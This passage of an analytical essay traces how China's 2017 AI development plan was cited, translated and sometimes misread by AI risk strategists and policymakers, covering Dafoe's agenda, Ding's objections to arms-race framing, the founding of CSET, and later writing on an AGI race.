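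Duettmann and colleagues used two translations of the same document without explaining why. In its summary, the Future of Life Institute wrote that China aims to be the world's "premier" innovation centre, which is Kania's wording. "Premier" fits the idea of a race better than "major" would, but nothing in the summary suggests that anyone chose it for that reason.

### A sales target that turned into a budget

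Writers repeated the plan's numbers more widely than its wording, and sometimes introduced errors. Ding's report had correctly converted the 2030 targets to about $150 billion for the core AI industry and $1.5 trillion for related industries. The table by Duettmann and colleagues gave $1.5 trillion as the target for "China's AI industry", which they called ambitious but possible. The Future of Life Institute gave the $150 billion figure but wrote that China wanted to reach it "in the next few years", although the plan had set the target thirteen years ahead. A 2018 article in Foreign Policy gave the right amount and date, and added that Canada, France and Singapore were competing too.

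Duettmann and colleagues made a more serious error about government spending. They wrote that China had "severely outspent" the US government on AI, relying on an article that compared $1.2 billion of unclassified American spending in 2016 with $150 billion that the Chinese government had supposedly committed in its current five-year plan. Shortly before this claim, in their chapter on military strategy, they had warned that experts might slightly sensationalise translations to gain reputation and press coverage, and that exaggerations in the two countries could feed each other.

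The comparison sets one year against five. The Chinese figure of $150 billion is also far too high to fit CSET's later estimate of research spending in 2018. Even at the top of CSET's range, five years of spending would come to $42 billion. But $150 billion is almost exactly what the State Council wanted China's core AI companies to be producing by 2030. Somebody probably misread that industrial output target as a promise of public money, although the quoted passage does not show where the number came from. If so, the plan did help some AI risk strategists to see a contest between states, but partly because somebody had misread it.

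The same report had better evidence about who was trying to build AGI. It cited a 2017 survey by Seth Baum that found 45 AGI projects worldwide. Just over half were in the United States, and nearly all were in either the United States or allied countries. The few in China and Russia had strong ties to the international academic community or to Western organisations. Baum concluded that AGI research was relatively cooperative. Duettmann and colleagues also reported that most Chinese AI researchers thought AGI too distant to need special attention, and that some well-known ones opposed building it because of the risks.

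Even so, the strategists worried about a race between states because of the incentives. AGI could bring profits as well as power, so they expected more developers to seek it than had ever sought nuclear weapons. Satellites can find uranium plants and rocket sites, but an inspector looking at a data centre would struggle to tell a dangerous project from a harmless one. If a country's adversaries even suspected that it was close to an AGI that could give it lasting control, they would have a strong reason to accept almost any loss to stop it.

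A public goal of world leadership matters more in this argument because not everyone can check what others are doing. It could make an American official suspicious of ordinary Chinese AI research, so the plan could contribute to a race even if it did not start one in China. But that depends on officials believing that China was pursuing AGI, and most of those who quoted the plan in Washington in 2017 and 2018 were worried about industry and weapons.

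### Dafoe's race without the plan

Dafoe finished the first draft of his agenda in July 2017, the month the plan came out, and published version 1.0 on 27 August 2018. He defined a technology race as one in which being ahead of rivals brings large gains, so competitors have a reason to trade away safety and other values.

Dafoe offered researchers a proposition to test, that a race becomes more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks. He also cited an economic model in which competition is fiercest when the competitors are far apart, and he left the question open. The State Council's goal for 2020 was to catch up. If the proposition is right, a China that closed the gap would make the world more dangerous even if it wanted only better hospitals and factories. If the economic model is right, catching up could ease the competition.

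His agenda contains plenty about China, but none of it depends on the plan. He gave AlphaGo as an example of a possible "Sputnik moment" and noted that it had mostly affected people in China, Japan, South Korea and other places where Go is esteemed. In the economics chapter, he discussed countries that support national champions and asked how much China gained from its large market, its data and its exclusion of foreign companies. The notes to that chapter cite Canada's national AI strategy, but not China's.

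He also did not think a contest with China was unavoidable. He listed six conditions that make international agreements easier, and judged AI worse than other fields on four of them, such as how easily each side could check the other's compliance. But he thought relations between China and the West favoured an agreement, because they were "relatively cooperative" compared with those in other arms races. He proposed several kinds of international body, from an agency that would only set safety standards to one that would develop advanced AI itself, outside the control of any great power.

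Dafoe certainly knew about the plan, since he is thanked for comments in Ding's March 2018 report, and the missing citations do not prove that he ignored it. Nine of the 18 people in Ding's acknowledgements also appear in Dafoe's, including Miles Brundage, Ben Garfinkel, Jade Leung and Helen Toner. Ding also thanked Elsa Kania, who had made the case for rivalry; Jimmy Goodrich, who had written about companies leading the state; and Brian Tse, who wanted cooperation.

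The plan probably reached the people who set the field's research questions mainly through this small group of readers. Ding described China to them as having a divided bureaucracy, strong private companies and about half the AI capability of the United States. A strategist who learned about the plan from him had less reason to expect a close race than one who had read Schmidt's speech.

### Objections to the word "race"

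The first AI risk researchers to criticise the story of an AI race at length also accepted part of it. In the abstract of *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the rhetoric reflected "real shifts in strategy", such as companies competing for a few talented researchers and states such as China announcing goals for global leadership. They wrote in November 2017, so they almost certainly had the plan in mind. They then examined the harm that both a race and the story of a race could do, such as encouraging developers to cut corners. The paper shared a best-paper award at the conference where they presented it, according to Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

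Dafoe cited them on the bad effects of describing AI as a race, but still used "Race Dynamics" as a heading. He probably couldn't have avoided this, because someone who wants to prevent a race has to explain what would cause one, and each explanation makes the idea more familiar. Duettmann and colleagues hoped that people could describe AI as a shared project, with the physics laboratory CERN as a model, but they doubted that better language would overcome strong incentives to compete.

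Paul Scharre of CNAS came from the circle that had done most to publicise the rivalry reading, but by 2019 he had reached much the same conclusion as Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh. He argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the perception of a race was more dangerous to each country than falling behind, because it would lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems in a hurry.

Ding objected to the arms race comparison itself. In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, he said an arms race needs something the competitors can count. Britain and France could count each other's ironclad warships in the nineteenth century, and the Americans and Soviets could count missiles, but AI has no such unit. Countries compete over how well they absorb foreign advances and spread them through their economies, often while their companies work together on common standards.

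He used a hypothetical joint cancer research project, worth ten points to China and eight to the United States, to show what a government loses by thinking only about rivalry. A US government that cared only about its lead over China would refuse because China would gain two points more, while one that wanted its own people to be healthier would accept. Someone who believed in the rivalry reading would ask whether China could use its extra two points to threaten the United States, which the example leaves out. That seems unlikely for most medical research, but it is a serious worry for some AI research.

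In the same interview, Ding repeated his view that the plan mostly reflected existing momentum. He also said that "robot alienation" could, "depending on how you read that", anticipate a conflict between human and AI goals. Wei Dai had made a similar guess two years earlier. But Ding warned that principles like these would have no effect unless somebody enforced them and paid for the research.

Ding wanted strategists to pay attention to China, which he ranked second only to the United States in overall AI capability, including its potential to invest in AGI projects. He also thought American officials would use China as a "bogeyman" even if its capabilities were weaker than reported. He cited a leaked memo from the US National Security Council that gave China's progress in AI as a reason to centralise the American 5G network, without really explaining the connection. On his account, the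 political effect of a claim about China may depend less on its accuracy than on how useful it is to someone in Washington.

### Other causes of the change

In early September 2017, Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. A few days later, Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that competition between countries for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. Both remarks were short, quotable and in the news, unlike the Chinese plan, which contained a long list of tasks. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whose work Dafoe recommended, opened the main text of *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) with Putin's remark.

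Horowitz thought the importance of being first would depend on where military AI came from. If private companies produced most of the technology, it might spread quickly and an early lead would soon disappear. If armies found commercial AI hard to adapt, existing powers such as China and the United States could gain more from being first. Which of these happened would depend on the technology, and neither Putin nor the State Council could decide it.

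Putin's remark helps explain why so many people started talking about states and AI that autumn, but not why AI risk strategists concentrated on China. He was speaking for Russia, and they had picked out China at Foresight's workshop before he spoke. China by then had large technology companies and many AI researchers, which seems enough to explain the choice. The plan would have been a further reason for anyone who had read the news in late July.

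The trade conflict appears more clearly in the strategists' writing. Duettmann and colleagues listed "dueling tariff proposals" between the United States and China among the developments that made coordination more urgent. Dafoe suggested that worries about China extracting technology from Western companies were arguably behind President Trump's trade war. Both presented the conflict as a reason for concern about relations between states, whereas strategists usually cited the plan as a fact about China. But the conflict and the plan are hard to separate, because Chinese industrial policy was one of the Americans' complaints.

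Kai-Fu Lee's book *AI Superpowers*, which described AI as a field dominated by the United States and China, came out in September 2018 and reached far more readers than anything from the Future of Humanity Institute. It may have popularized this view, but it came too late to have caused the change among AI risk strategists, because Foresight had already held both workshops and Ding and Dafoe had already published their reports. Also in 2018, Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Ding published an article whose title expressed their own view, *Beyond the AI Arms Race*.

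Governments were also becoming interested in AI for their own reasons. Hogarth's June 2018 essay *AI Nationalism* started from the speed of progress in machine learning and set out three ways that progress could cause instability. This explanation applies to every country with an AI strategy, and there were at least nine by that summer. It also means that if Beijing had published nothing, strategists would still have had British, French and Canadian plans to read, but none from a rival of America's size with a target date for leading the world in AI.

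### The founding of CSET

The creation of CSET, the Georgetown centre where Hannas and Chang work, is the clearest sign of how much AI risk funders had come to care about states. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, announced a $55 million grant to start it. Jason Matheny, a former director of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, became head of CSET, and Toner became its director of strategy. Open Philanthropy was already supporting the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the Oxford group where Ding and Dafoe worked, which acknowledged the support in its 2018 annual report.

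These people were only weakly linked to the plan. Toner and Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, had both commented on Ding's report, so they knew a good deal about the plan before the grant. But so did most people in the field by then, and a funder who expected governments to become involved in advanced AI had reason enough to want better advice for them. The rivalry between the two countries was a reason to put such a centre in Washington, and would have been even without the plan.

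CSET's researchers have since supported both sides of the argument. Acharya and Arnold's low estimate of Chinese spending weakened the case for an American spending race, while Hannas and Chang's claims about AGI strengthened it. The low estimate is hard to reconcile with the view that Open Philanthropy's money simply produced claims of a China threat. The weight CSET put on brain-inspired papers also makes it hard to argue that the money produced only sober analysis.

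### What would show that the plan mattered

The best evidence would be the July 2017 draft of Dafoe's agenda. If it already contained the chapters on races between countries, the plan could hardly have prompted them. If he added those chapters over the following year, the plan would be one of several possible reasons, and his notes or letters might show which applied. Open Philanthropy's internal case for the CSET grant could provide similar evidence.

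A strategist who changed an argument because of something found only in the plan would also be useful evidence. The 2030 deadline is the obvious candidate, because a researcher who expected AGI around then might have worried more about China after learning of it. The documents from 2017 to 2019 generally mention the deadline as background. Duettmann reported that many participants at the 2017 workshop gave significant weight to AGI arriving within 25 years and some weight to it arriving in as little as five to ten, but she did not connect these dates with China's deadline.

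On the evidence so far, the plan looks like a contributing cause and probably not the main one. The belief that racing is dangerous came from older theory, and the belief that states might race was present at a workshop whose report never mentions the plan. The plan then gave strategists an official statement to cite, a date, and some large numbers that they did not always understand. It had a greater effect on policymakers in Washington, and AI risk strategists then had to deal with policymakers who believed in the race.

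### The plan in the AGI debate since 2024

By 2025, writers no longer needed the plan to introduce the idea of a contest between states. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the University of Pennsylvania, is about competition for AGI, particularly between the United States and China. Its contributors disagreed about whether the greatest danger was the race itself or the period before AGI, when nobody can be sure who is close. They also disagreed about whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive abilities into more hands. They considered traditional arms control a poor fit, and one of their alternatives was an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

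Writers who still cite the plan mostly use it to show that China's current interests and policies go back years. Johnson uses it to show that China has long been interested in AGI, which makes the present race look like the result of a settled policy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute cites it as evidence that China has long been willing to discuss AI governance, which supports the case for an international agreement. The LessWrong commenter of 2026 cited the plan to calm readers who saw the latest Five-Year Plan as a sudden declaration.

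In 2017, readers used the plan to predict what China would do. These later writers use it to interpret what China is doing now, although better evidence is available. The March 2026 Five-Year Plan is clearer about general AI, and Xi's July 2026 speech is clearer about safety. An American official deciding whether to slow down or propose talks would learn more from either of them than from the 2017 plan, and even more from what Chinese laboratories are training.
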